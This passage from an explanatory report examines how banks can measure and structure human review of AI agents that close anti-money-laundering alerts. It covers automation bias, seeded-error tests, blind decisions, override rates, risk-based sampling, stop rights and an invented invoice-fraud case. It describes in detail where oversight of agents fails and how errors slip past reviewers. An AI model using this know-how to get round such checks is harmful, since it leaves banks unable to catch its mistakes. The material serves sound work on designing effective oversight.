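The odds are p / (1 − p), and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the known answers. If both were 1, for example, a 30% estimate would become 54%, turning a "no" into a "yes". With feedback at 20%, the pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities, corrected for each user and then for the group, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

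A bank could similarly ask reviewers how likely each closure is to be wrong, then adjust their estimates using cases with known outcomes. This would require many such cases, and the true outcome of an alert is rarely as certain as a laboratory result.

### Quotas and the effort of disagreeing

A bank that gives reviewers three minutes per closure instead of six halves the time needed for full review, to about 430 hours. This saves money only if the reviewers don't miss many more errors, and the bank can't tell from timesheets whether they do.

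The research on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a time limit didn't change how often bad advice overturned a correct judgment, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. In Bagashvili's experiment, employees who took longer tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was much stronger with the chatbot (0.44) than without it (0.16). Employees with the chatbot may have used the extra time to check its answers, though the thesis doesn't establish this. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate when the analysis controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

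Extra work can discourage reviewers from disagreeing, even without a quota. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but their overall accuracy didn't fall because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The same trade-off would be worse for a bank, since a missed escalation usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page memo, the bank should expect to miss more escalations.

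Pay didn't help in that experiment. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, although it was only £0.75.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers learn to recognise suspicious activity by investigating alerts themselves. If an agent takes over that work, they get less practice and may become worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

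Some recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

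There is no comparable measurement for financial-crime analysts. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. In Bagashvili's experiment, neither age nor experience predicted how well employees did with the chatbot. He takes this as a sign that AI can bring junior staff to the level of senior staff. But a bank that relies on this may not discover for years that its junior staff can't investigate an alert without help.

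Automation bias can appear on a reviewer's first day, but loss of skill builds up over months, so a short trial before a bank adopts an agent can't detect that loss. To detect it, the bank can have reviewers investigate some alerts without the agent every few months and compare the results over time.

### When people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed greater gains. Combining the two also tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that a person and an agent are more likely to work well together on writing a SAR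 narrative than on deciding whether to close an alert.

Human-AI combinations can still do well on decisions, despite the average. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. The AI did better than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a combination to do worse than the AI alone in that situation, but reviewers with the AI did better on most requirements. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

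One likely reason is that the work consisted of separate requirements, which a reviewer could check one by one instead of accepting or rejecting a whole argument. A bank could divide the review of an alert in the same way, asking whether the agent looked at every large counterparty, compared the deposits with earlier years and confirmed the source of funds.

The stage at which people see the AI's answer may also matter. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, and AI assistance was particularly useful as a quality-control step. The specialists often did better than the AI on total counts, but typically not at identifying individual events. One specialist relied on the AI too much.

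An anti-money-laundering team has also reported good results, but they are harder to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags suspected money mules, people who move criminals' money through their accounts, and explains each alert in writing. In its first month with three analysts, the share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies worthwhile alerts rose from about 129 to 269 a month. But this measure leaves out mules the system missed. If the analysts who read the explanations also decided which alerts were worthwhile, anchoring could have raised the share.

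These results support a narrower version of a 2022 criticism by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy. He examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect. The policies could therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. The default-judgment study suggests that review can work, but only testing it on a particular task can establish that it works there.

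Few organisations seem to have taken up his proposal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The EU's 2024 Regulation requires meaningful human intervention in some decisions, but doesn't expressly require banks to measure how many errors this intervention catches.

### Choosing which closures to check

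A bank can find more errors in the same time by checking the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the 75 errors lie in the riskiest tenth of closures, and the reviewer still spots half of the errors in the closures she checks.

| What she reviews | Closures | Hours | Errors among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8,625 | 863 | 75 | 38 |
| Random 5% | 431 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
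| Random 10% | 863 | 86 | 8 | 4 |
| Riskiest 10% | 863 | 86 | 38 | 19 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth finds about five times as many errors as reviewing a random sample of the same size. Each error found takes under five hours of work instead of 23.

The gain depends on how well the bank can predict where its agent will make errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The agent's own confidence is a weak basis for the ranking, because an agent that has misunderstood a payment may still report high confidence. A bank could instead prioritize closures that involve many counterparties or rely on a document from the customer, and cases in which the agent left records unopened.

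The bank still needs a random sample, because the ranking may be wrong and criminals may learn to look low-risk. The two can be combined. Suppose a reviewer who misses nothing checks the riskiest tenth and finds 38 errors, then checks 598 random closures from the other 7,762 and finds three. The estimated total is

38 + 7,762 × 3/598 ≈ 77

The bank would estimate 380 errors if it treated the riskiest tenth of closures as typical of them all, and 38 if it ignored the other nine tenths.

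A random sample without any errors can also set an upper limit on the error rate. If 0.5% of closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 598 in a row without an error would be

(1 − 0.005)^598 ≈ 0.05

If a reviewer finds no errors in 598 randomly selected closures, and would have recognised any error, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 43 missed escalations among the 8,625 closures.

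If she recognises half the errors, the same result shows only that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.5%, she would have to check 1,197 closures without finding an error. The illustrative agent, whose true error rate is 0.87%, would have about a 7% chance of passing the 598-closure test with this reviewer, compared with about 0.5% if she never missed an error.

Even a perfect reviewer could miss a systematic fault that affects a rare kind of payment. If that kind makes up 0.2% of closures, a random sample of 598 has a 30% chance of containing none. The bank should therefore draw extra samples from unusual products and customer groups, and start sampling again after it changes the agent.

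### Seeded errors

A bank can measure what share of errors a reviewer recognises by adding wrong closures to her queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches half, the bank can double the number of errors she finds in other samples to estimate how many they contain. In the random 5% sample she found two errors, so the sample probably contained about four. That suggests about 80 errors among all the closures, close to the true number of 75.

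The correction depends on how precisely the test measures the reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors might have a true catch rate between 27% and 73%, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Seeded errors can also be too easy. Staff who create them may change a digit or swap a name, the kind of slip participants corrected most often in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer could score 82% on such errors and still miss most errors of judgment. Real closures that the bank later found to be wrong make better test cases, though they leave out the types of error nobody has caught.

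The frequency of seeds also affects the result. A reviewer will probably be more alert when one closure in ten is a seed than when real errors turn up once in 115. Epping and colleagues' field experiment suggests this could be useful, since users missed less when they got feedback on more positive cases. A bank could therefore seed errors permanently to keep reviewers alert, but it shouldn't assume that reviewers would do as well without the seeds. It also has to keep the seeds out of its real records, so that nobody files a report on an invented customer.

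### Blind decisions

In a blind second decision, the reviewer investigates the alert and records her answer before she sees the agent's. This prevents the agent's draft from anchoring her, and she may find evidence that the agent left out. It also gives her practice at investigating. But it takes much longer than six minutes if the agent normally gathers the records, so a bank can use it only for a sample of alerts.

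The reviewer may still guess the agent's answer. If the blind sample contains only alerts that the agent closed, she knows its answer to each one, so the bank should mix in some that the agent escalated.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a language researcher and two anti-money-laundering practitioners, one junior and one senior, used the same instructions to rate 28 examples of models' reasoning about transactions. The junior practitioner judged that the model had correctly matched the evidence to a laundering pattern in 96.4% of the examples, and the senior in 67.9%. Agreement among the three raters was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement arose because the raters read the instructions differently, which also happens in banks.

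People can get factual questions wrong. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), people answered questions about companies' financial reports with 82.8% accuracy, which the researchers treat as an upper limit for analysts with tighter deadlines. The researchers also had to revise 82 of their own reference answers, mostly because the answers were incomplete. So when a blind reviewer and the agent disagree, a third person should check the records without knowing which answer came from the agent.

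Blind decisions can also make ordinary review look better than it is, because they show what a reviewer can do without a draft, and in her daily work she starts with one. To measure the draft's influence, a bank can give similar alerts to two groups of reviewers, one with the draft and one without, and compare their missed escalations.

### Override rates

The override rate, the share of the agent's recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to collect because the software can record it automatically. *Managing Sanctions Alert Fatigue and Strengthening Level 1 Compliance*, a guide for practitioners, recommends keeping a time-stamped record of the agent's original recommendation, the evidence for it and the analyst's final decision.

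The override rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. In the illustrative bank, a perfect reviewer would override 75 of the 8,625 closures, or 0.87%. A reviewer who reopened 3% at random would override about 259 but catch only about two of the 75 errors. A manager who judged them by their override rates would think the second reviewer more than three times as diligent.

A minimum override rate would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by reopening harmless alerts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that attempts to remove automation bias can cause systematic overcorrection, although it accepts that too much correction may serve the purpose of oversight better than too little. A bank should record what happens to each alert after an override. If second investigations nearly always reach the same conclusion as the agent, the reviewer is probably reopening the wrong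 alerts.

Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. If the rate falls from 2% to 0.2% in six months, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Seeded errors can distinguish the two, because reviewers would catch fewer of them only if they had become less careful.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A bank might add a second reviewer and reopen an alert if either reviewer objects. If each misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2).

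Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they read the same draft. Suppose that in 20 out of 100 wrong closures, the draft leaves out the payment that matters. Both reviewers catch the other 80 and miss these 20, so the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss

m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers.

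Some errors are also harder to catch than others, so reviewers can miss the same ones even if they never influence each other. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of easy errors and 35% of hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but both miss 6.25%, more than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because the hard errors are hard for both.

To measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap, the bank can give both the same seeded errors and count how many they both miss. To reduce the overlap, it can have one reviewer check the agent's draft while the other sees only the customer's records and a list of what the agent opened. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first decided, because she may anchor on that decision.

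## Who reviews what: dividing the work between agents and people

After a bank has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it still has to decide which of the agent's outputs they will review, and whether they will do so before or after each one takes effect. FIS's agent can't close a case until an analyst confirms its recommendation, whereas Starling's agent issues the decision itself. A bank can also have an agent check decisions that people have already made, or let an agent stop a payment for a few hours while someone investigates. Most banks will need more than one of these arrangements, because a careless email to a suspect does a different kind of damage from a wrongly closed alert.

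### A person approves every output

When a person has to approve everything, they have a chance to catch each mistake before it does harm, and the bank can name the employee who approved each decision. Most institutions still rely heavily on people. In a survey by the software company SymphonyAI and the publication AML Intelligence, 76.3% reviewed alerts manually or with only partial automation, according to Help Net Security's *Symphony Risk Intelligence uses AI agents to streamline financial crime investigations* (2026). SymphonyAI sells agents for this work, so it benefits if banks see manual review as outdated.

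Compliance staff at US banks often regard human approval as compulsory. KPMG's *Mind the gaps* draws on interviews with 20 of them in early 2026, one of whom said that a computer can't be "the last actor on an audit log" for a SAR decision. KPMG, which sells a service that supplies investigators for this kind of oversight, concludes that regulators won't accept AI as the final decision-maker on any case. American anti-money-laundering law doesn't expressly forbid this, so the interviews are better evidence of what banks expect from examiners than of what the law requires.

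The same article reports that AI agents are eliminating 80 to 90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening. An alert hasn't been eliminated if a person still has to approve its closure, so either some banks already exempt sanctions alerts from human approval, or the figure counts alerts that agents only recommended closing.

Full approval takes the most time where it finds the fewest errors. In the illustrative bank with 10,000 alerts, a reviewer checking the agent's closures finds a wrong one about every eleven and a half hours. The cost of human review also makes it an obvious target for savings. When an agent performs a customer-service task in banking, human oversight makes up an estimated 70 to 75% of the variable cost and the language model 20 to 25%, according to an October 2026 McKinsey report cited in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but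 governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. If alert review has a similar split, halving the checks would save at least 35% of the variable cost, while halving the price of the model would save at most 12.5%.

Full approval therefore suits outputs that are few and serious, such as SARs, account closures and messages to people outside the bank.

### Agents close low-risk alerts and people check samples

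Under this arrangement, the bank defines a class of low-risk alerts that the agent investigates and closes by itself, and people re-examine a sample. Madhu Nadig, chief technology officer of the vendor Flagright, says in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that agents can clear a backlog of low-risk alerts in minutes. Bretton AI offers something similar for first-level reviews.

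McKinsey's 2025 *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* goes further, with people handling only the most complex exceptions, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total, and coaching the agents. Another agent checks that each task meets the required standard, and people check samples.

Automatic closure is older than AI agents. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication* describes earlier systems that scored each alert and discarded those below a threshold. An agent that reads the account history before closing an alert uses more evidence than a threshold does. But a threshold gives the same result every time, so a tester can list exactly which alerts it would discard. Agents are less predictable. In published evaluations that McKinsey reviewed, the least consistent system gave a different answer to the same input in about one run in four.

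One bank in McKinsey's report required agents that help take on new customers to be at least 80% accurate and 70% consistent. An agent that changed its answer in one run out of four would meet the consistency standard. The accuracy standard would be nearly useless for first-level alerts, because so many of them are false positives that software could meet it by closing every alert unread.

If the agent decides which alerts are low-risk, one misjudgement is enough to close an alert without a person seeing it. It is safer to use fixed criteria that the agent can't change, such as a small amount, few counterparties and no reliance on documents from the customer. These criteria will sometimes be wrong too, but the bank can find every alert they classed as low-risk.

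### People investigate first and the agent checks them

A bank can also have its analysts decide cases first and then have an agent check their work for mistakes. The analysts stay in practice, and they reach their decisions without an agent's draft to bias them. The agent can read every file, whereas a human quality team would read only a sample. In the HKMA's first trials of generative AI with banks, language models analysed every case narrative, according to an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

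Suppose analysts close 8,625 alerts, 75 of them wrongly, and the agent flags 85% of the wrong closures and 10% of the right ones. A colleague then has to review 919 files, of which 64, about one in 14, contain a real error. If she reread every closure, only one file in 115 would contain an error. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent recognises the errors analysts missed as easily as any others, when it may miss the same ones.

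The agent should search the customer's records itself. If it reads only the analyst's narrative, it can find contradictions but not a payment she left out. Someone else should handle the files it flags, since the analyst has already made up her mind about them.

This arrangement saves no time on the first investigation, so vendors have little reason to promote it and banks with a backlog don't have time to use it for every alert. It is better suited to second-level decisions, such as a decision not to file a SAR after several hours of work, because there are fewer of them and a mistake usually ends the inquiry.

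### An agent holds a payment until a person decides

Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer, so a bank can let an agent block a suspicious payment immediately, provided a person confirms or lifts the hold within a set time. *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) describes a large bank that had trouble with shell companies moving scam proceeds. The bank combined tools that freeze payments in near real time with close support from investigators.

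The case for holding a payment is that the bank can release an innocent one a few hours later but may never recover a stolen one. Even so, a hold can make a business miss a deadline or leave someone without money for rent.

The Hong Kong bank's figures suggest that the agent's power should stop short of closing accounts. A machine-learning model gave a high-risk rating to customers whom the old model had rated medium-risk. Of these customers, the bank escalated 70% for investigation and eventually ended its relationship with 40%, so at least 43% of those it escalated remained customers. Some of them may have been guilty, but a model that closed accounts immediately would have removed them all.

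A deadline works only if the bank has enough staff to meet it. If an agent holds 40 payments in an hour on a Friday afternoon and each takes 20 minutes to review, the bank has over 13 hours of work. To finish within four hours, it needs four investigators on duty.

The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody responds in time. If the hold continues by default, a shortage of staff can turn a four-hour delay into a week in which the customer can't use the money. If the payment goes through by default, a criminal can trigger many false holds so that investigators fall behind and fraudulent payments are released unreviewed. A reasonable compromise is to alert a senior investigator an hour before the deadline and release the payment unless a named person extends the hold and gives a reason. The law may also limit how long the hold can last. In the UK, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect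 fraud can delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual time.

### The dispute over automatic closure

Supporters of automatic closure point out that the alternative is often a long queue. Nadig describes a team that can investigate 1,000 alerts a week while its systems produce several thousand. Even if only 1,500 arrived each week, 5,000 would be waiting after ten weeks, and a new alert would wait five weeks for an analyst. Until then, any crime behind that alert would go uninvestigated, just as if the alert had been closed. US regulators penalised Shinhan Bank America after chronic understaffing contributed to a large backlog and late SARs, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.

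Human decisions are also inconsistent. The junior and senior practitioners in *AMLworld-Compact* disagreed widely about the same examples. McKinsey says agents' investigation reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. The conclusion of a complete report can still be wrong, but it is harder to check when sections are missing.

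Delay hurts innocent customers as well. If the bank holds the garden centre owner's payment to his plant supplier, he may wait days for a careful analyst to read his file, when an agent could clear him in seconds. Delay also helps a guilty customer if the bank has not held his payments, because he can empty the account before anyone looks at it.

Opponents reply that managers can at least see a queue, count the alerts in it and hire more analysts, whereas a wrongly closed alert looks like finished work.

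Automation can also repeat one fault across far more transactions than any analyst could handle. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that Metro Bank had failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion after installing an automated system in June 2016. A data error made the system ignore transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, and any later ones until the bank updated the account record, according to the International Compliance Association's *Inadequate AML monitoring resulted in Metro Bank’s £16.6m fine*. When the bank later reviewed the transactions, it filed 153 more SARs and closed 43 accounts, according to SteelEye's *Metro Bank Fine*.

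Metro's system was not an AI agent, and its fault came before the review stage. The transactions never produced alerts, so human reviewers wouldn't have seen them either. The case is good evidence that an automated fault can last for years without anyone fixing it, and an agent that misread one kind of invoice could similarly repeat its mistake. But the case doesn't show whether agents or analysts make better decisions.

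A stable blind spot is also easier to exploit, because a criminal who learns that a certain kind of payment never leads to questions can keep using it. Human teams have blind spots too, but those blind spots change with the person on duty.

Part of the disagreement is about what the agent replaces. An agent that misses 15% of necessary escalations does worse than a perfect analyst, but it may do better than a tired one with 80 alerts to close that day. To compare the agent with its own analysts, a bank has to measure both sets of misses in the same way.

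The other part is what the bank does with the time it saves. Suppose an agent closes the 5,000 least risky of 10,000 alerts, which frees 500 hours of first-level work but misses 15 cases that analysts would have escalated. The bank can use those hours for 100 extra second-level investigations of five hours each. If more than 15 of them uncover crimes that the bank would otherwise have missed, the gains outweigh the losses, assuming the cases are equally serious. If the bank dismisses the analysts instead, it saves on wages but still misses the 15 cases. The compliance leaders KPMG interviewed mostly wanted to handle more work with the same staff, but KPMG says that senior executives often look for a return through job cuts.

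On current evidence, automatic closure is defensible for narrow, well-defined classes of alert that people regularly re-investigate. It is much harder to defend for all first-level review, because the best general-purpose model in Bretton's test passed only 43% of cases.

### What the productivity figures measure

McKinsey's 2025 article claimed that agents could raise productivity by 200 to 2,000%, partly because one person can supervise 20 or more of them. A gain of 2,000% means 21 times as much output per person. But according to the article, people would still handle up to 15 or 20% of cases. If those took as long as an average case used to, and every other case took no human time, output per person would be five to seven times as high. To reach 21 times, people would have to handle fewer than one case in 20, and even fewer if those cases were harder than average, as exceptions usually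 are.

McKinsey's October 2026 report said productivity in its own projects had roughly doubled, with equal or better quality, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese press report. The results came mainly from European banks in 2025 and 2026. This gain of about 100% is half the low end of the earlier range. It fits reasonably well with McKinsey's other finding that human time spent on transaction-monitoring investigations fell by more than 40%, which works out to at least 1.67 times the output for the same human time. McKinsey advises banks on these projects, so even these lower figures come from an interested party.

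FIS's first customer, Amalgamated Bank, projects much larger savings from the agent, according to The Paypers: more than 90% of first-level review time, about 98% of second-level investigation time and more than 80% of the time spent preparing SAR narratives. If a second-level investigation now takes two to eight hours, as Sanction Scanner estimates, a 98% cut would leave between two and ten minutes. An analyst can confirm a recommendation in that time, but she can't search a complicated customer's records for what the agent left out.

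Vendors' figures for sanctions screening are weak evidence of how well agents perform. In a trial at an unnamed client, SymphonyAI found that its agents agreed with investigators in over 98% of cases and presented this as evidence of "remarkable accuracy". But true matches are so rare that dismissing every alert would probably score even higher. Bretton AI's *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* advertises up to 100% automation of first-level sanctions reviews, but that figure measures only how much of the work the agent does.

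The HKMA's figures are more useful than vendors' figures because it doesn't sell the software, though it does want banks to adopt AI. In its first generative AI trials, banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30 to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. HKMA (2024) lists another benefit of adoption: banks using AI in their monitoring turned a higher share of alerts into reports without making the system less effective. A higher share alone would prove little, since a bank can also raise it by discarding alerts it should have kept.

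The best Hong Kong result comes from an unnamed global bank that monitors more than a billion transactions a month. Rowena reports that the bank's false positives fell by 60% while its detection of suspicious activity rose two- to fourfold. A bank should want detection to rise when alerts fall. But the AI scored customers and transactions, and analysts still reviewed the cases.

Named banks have disclosed less. Commerzbank's former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, says in McKinsey's report that "all judgments remain with our team". Starling hasn't published its agent's false-positive rate or how many alerts the agent handles. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling £29 million over failings in its sanctions screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers in breach of a restriction. One failing was that managers had no information on how many sanctions alerts there were or how that number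 was changing. A bank would need the same kind of information to supervise an agent, though the fine concerned earlier systems and so isn't evidence against Starling's agent.

None of these figures measures how often an agent that closes alerts by itself misses one it should have escalated. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends treating banks' claims about AI adoption skeptically, because there is no clear definition of adoption or way to gauge its return. McKinsey's own 2026 survey gives another reason for caution. In that survey, 80% of respondents reported individual productivity gains from AI, but only 6% attributed a significant share of their company's operating profit to it, according to The Tribune's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns*.

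### Choosing an arrangement for each step

A bank can decide whether a step needs a person by asking whether it can undo the step, whom a mistake would affect, whether a reviewer can check the result against source records, and how quickly someone has to act.

| Step | Can the bank undo it? | Whom could a mistake hurt? | Can a reviewer check it? | How fast? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
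| Collect records from approved sources | Yes, by searching again | Few people, if access is lawful | Yes, from the query log | Seconds | Agent acts, people check samples |
| Close an alert in a narrow low-risk class | Only if someone discovers the mistake | Victims of an undetected crime | Yes, by investigating again | Days | Agent closes, people check samples |
| Close an alert because of a customer's document | Only if someone discovers the mistake | Victims of an undetected crime | Only with evidence from elsewhere | Days | Person approves |
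| Hold an outgoing payment | Yes, but not the harm from the delay | Customer and payee | Usually | Minutes | Agent holds, person confirms or lifts |
| Decide not to report after a full investigation | Only if someone reopens the case | Victims of an undetected crime | Yes, but it takes hours | Days | Person decides, agent checks |
| File a report or close an account | Not fully | The person named | Yes | Days | Person approves |

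How easily a bank can reverse a decision depends on whether it learns of the mistake, as well as on its software. A bank can reopen a closed alert with one click, but it won't unless it knows the alert was closed wrongly. A customer whose payment the bank has held will usually call within hours. So in practice a hold is much easier to reverse than a closed alert, even though it looks more drastic.

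When a step is both urgent and hard to undo, no division of work between agents and people handles it well, but the bank can often take a milder step instead. It can hold a payment rather than reject it, or restrict an account rather than close it. The agent can then act quickly and leave the permanent decision to a person.

Whether a reviewer can check the result matters more than how difficult the task seems. Adding up 4,000 payments is tedious for a person, but software can check the agent's total by repeating the sum. McKinsey found that agents did better on tasks whose results could be checked against data and worse on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour was plausible or whether bad news concerned the right person. A person should make those judgements, and she needs to see the records, because without them she would only be adding her opinion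 to the agent's.

A step can move from one arrangement to another as evidence accumulates. Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers* suggests starting with administrative tasks, such as organising and summarising documents, and leaving decisions about suspicion and reporting with designated staff. Moody's sells compliance tools, but the advice is cautious. However, an agent's success at summarising files is weak evidence that it can judge them. Before letting an agent close alerts, a bank should have it make recommendations on live cases while analysts decide them independently, as in the blind tests described earlier.

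Flagright offers a quicker method, in which the bank runs the agent on old alerts and compares the results with its analysts' decisions. This is a useful first test, but an agent scores higher for repeating the analysts' mistakes.

### Who may refuse, sign and stop the agent

Reviewers also need to know what they are responsible for. The table below gives one possible division of duties. The model owner is the manager responsible for the agent's setup and performance. The independent tester checks the agent but reports to someone other than the model owner.

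| Role | Checks | May refuse to | Signs | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level analyst | Drafts and sampled closures, against customer records | Accept a closure she can't verify | Her decision on each alert | Automatic closure of one type of alert |
| Investigator | Escalated cases, payment holds, links in a trace | Confirm a hold or name an owner without a source record | The findings of the investigation | The agent's work on a case |
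| Reporting officer | Whether the facts justify suspicion | Decide from a summary alone | The report, or the decision not to report | All automatic closure and report drafting |
| Model owner | Settings, access rights, error rates, changes in alert numbers | Release a version that hasn't passed its tests | The description of what the agent may do | The whole agent |
| Independent tester | Re-investigated closures, seeded errors, the records the agent keeps | Pass an agent whose decisions she can't reconstruct | The test report | The whole agent, if it exceeds an agreed error limit |
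| Outside counsel | Legal access, disclosure, evidence for court | File or send a claim the records don't support | Legal advice and court filings | Outside contact and searches in a legal case |
| Vendor | Software faults, security, changes to the underlying model | Run a configuration it knows to be unsafe | A statement of what each update changes | Its own service, after warning the bank if possible |

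Junior staff need the right to stop the agent because they are often the first to notice a fault. At Metro Bank, junior employees raised the monitoring problem several times in 2017 and 2018, but the bank didn't begin to fix it until April 2019 and didn't finish until December 2020. If any analyst could suspend one type of automatic closure, a bank would have to answer her concern before resuming those closures. The bank could also require the independent tester to agree before a manager switches the agent back on.

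False alarms would cost something, but a pause in one class of closures is cheap compared with reviewing 60 million transactions years later.

The model owner should treat a sudden fall in alerts as a possible fault. The HKMA fined Fubon Bank HK$4 million partly because the bank had no effective procedure for following up a substantial decrease in alerts, according to Finextra's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority fines Fubon Bank HK$4m*.

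A bank can stop its agent only if it has some other way to do the work. People would need more than 860 hours to review the illustrative agent's closures. If the agent makes those closures in a month and an analyst spends 140 hours a month on alerts, the bank needs about six analysts. A bank that has kept only two will be under pressure to leave a faulty agent running. It could arrange for temporary staff in advance, or suspend the agent only for the affected class of alerts and investigate the riskiest of them first.

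A bank remains responsible for an agent it buys from a vendor. Raymond Chan of the HKMA has said that it will never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a problem with its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The vendor should still have to tell the bank when it changes the underlying model, so that the bank can retest the agent. The model owner also has to keep the written description of the agent accurate. Moody's warns that examiners may compare what a bank says about its AI with how it actually uses it. If a bank tells examiners that analysts review every closure, but the analysts approve closures in batches of 200, it has to answer for the inaccurate description as well as the inadequate review.

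Many institutions don't have such a structure yet. According to the HKMA, more than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated the governance of their models across business, control and audit teams.

### A €2 million invoice fraud

An invented case shows how these arrangements work together. On Monday a European manufacturer pays €2 million on an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but contains new bank details. The money reaches a trading company's account in Hong Kong. By Wednesday morning, when the real supplier asks about its payment, the trading company has bought €1.3 million of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, from a dealer. The stablecoins have moved on, and some have reached an exchange in a third country. The other €700,000 is still in the Hong Kong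 account.

The manufacturer, the two banks and the manufacturer's recovery team use separate agents and can't see each other's files. The deadlines are targets for this example, not legal limits.

| Step | Agent's task | Reviewer | Check | Record | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the fraud | Compare the invoice with earlier ones and list the differences | A finance manager who didn't approve the payment | Calls the supplier on a number from the original contract | Invoices, note of the call | 30 minutes |
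| 2. Ask for the money back | Draft a recall request to the Hong Kong bank | Fraud investigator at the manufacturer's bank | Account, amount and payment reference match the bank's records | Request, time sent, reply | 1 hour after step 1 |
| 3. Hold what is left | Block payments out of the Hong Kong account and collect its history | Duty investigator at the Hong Kong bank | The balance comes from the reported payment and not from other business | Reason for the hold, start time, decision | Hold at once, decision within 4 hours |
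| 4. Report the suspicion | Draft the report and list linked accounts | The Hong Kong bank's reporting officer | Opens the records behind the main facts | Report and her reasons, kept apart from the ordinary file | Same day |
| 5. Get the bank's and dealer's records | Draft an application for a disclosure order | Outside counsel in Hong Kong | Evidence supports each statement, and the order covers the dealer's payout address | Application, evidence, order | File within 24 hours |
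| 6. Trace the stablecoins | Follow the transfers from the dealer and list the branches it skips | Tracing investigator A | Opens every transfer on the path and adds up the money that left it | Query log, transaction numbers, source of each label | 12 hours after the records arrive |
| 7. Ask the exchange to freeze the account | Draft the request | Outside counsel | Address is correct, and the request states what is still uncertain | Request and reply | 2 hours after step 6 |
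| 8. Prepare the court evidence | Assemble the exhibits and calculate the amounts under each possible taint rule | Tracing investigator B | Repeats the trace without seeing A's path | Both traces, any differences, corrections | 2 days after step 6 |
| 9. Look for missed warnings | Find earlier alerts about the account and similar closures | The Hong Kong bank's independent tester | Investigates a sample again from the original records | Results, reopened alerts, changes to the agent | 30 days |

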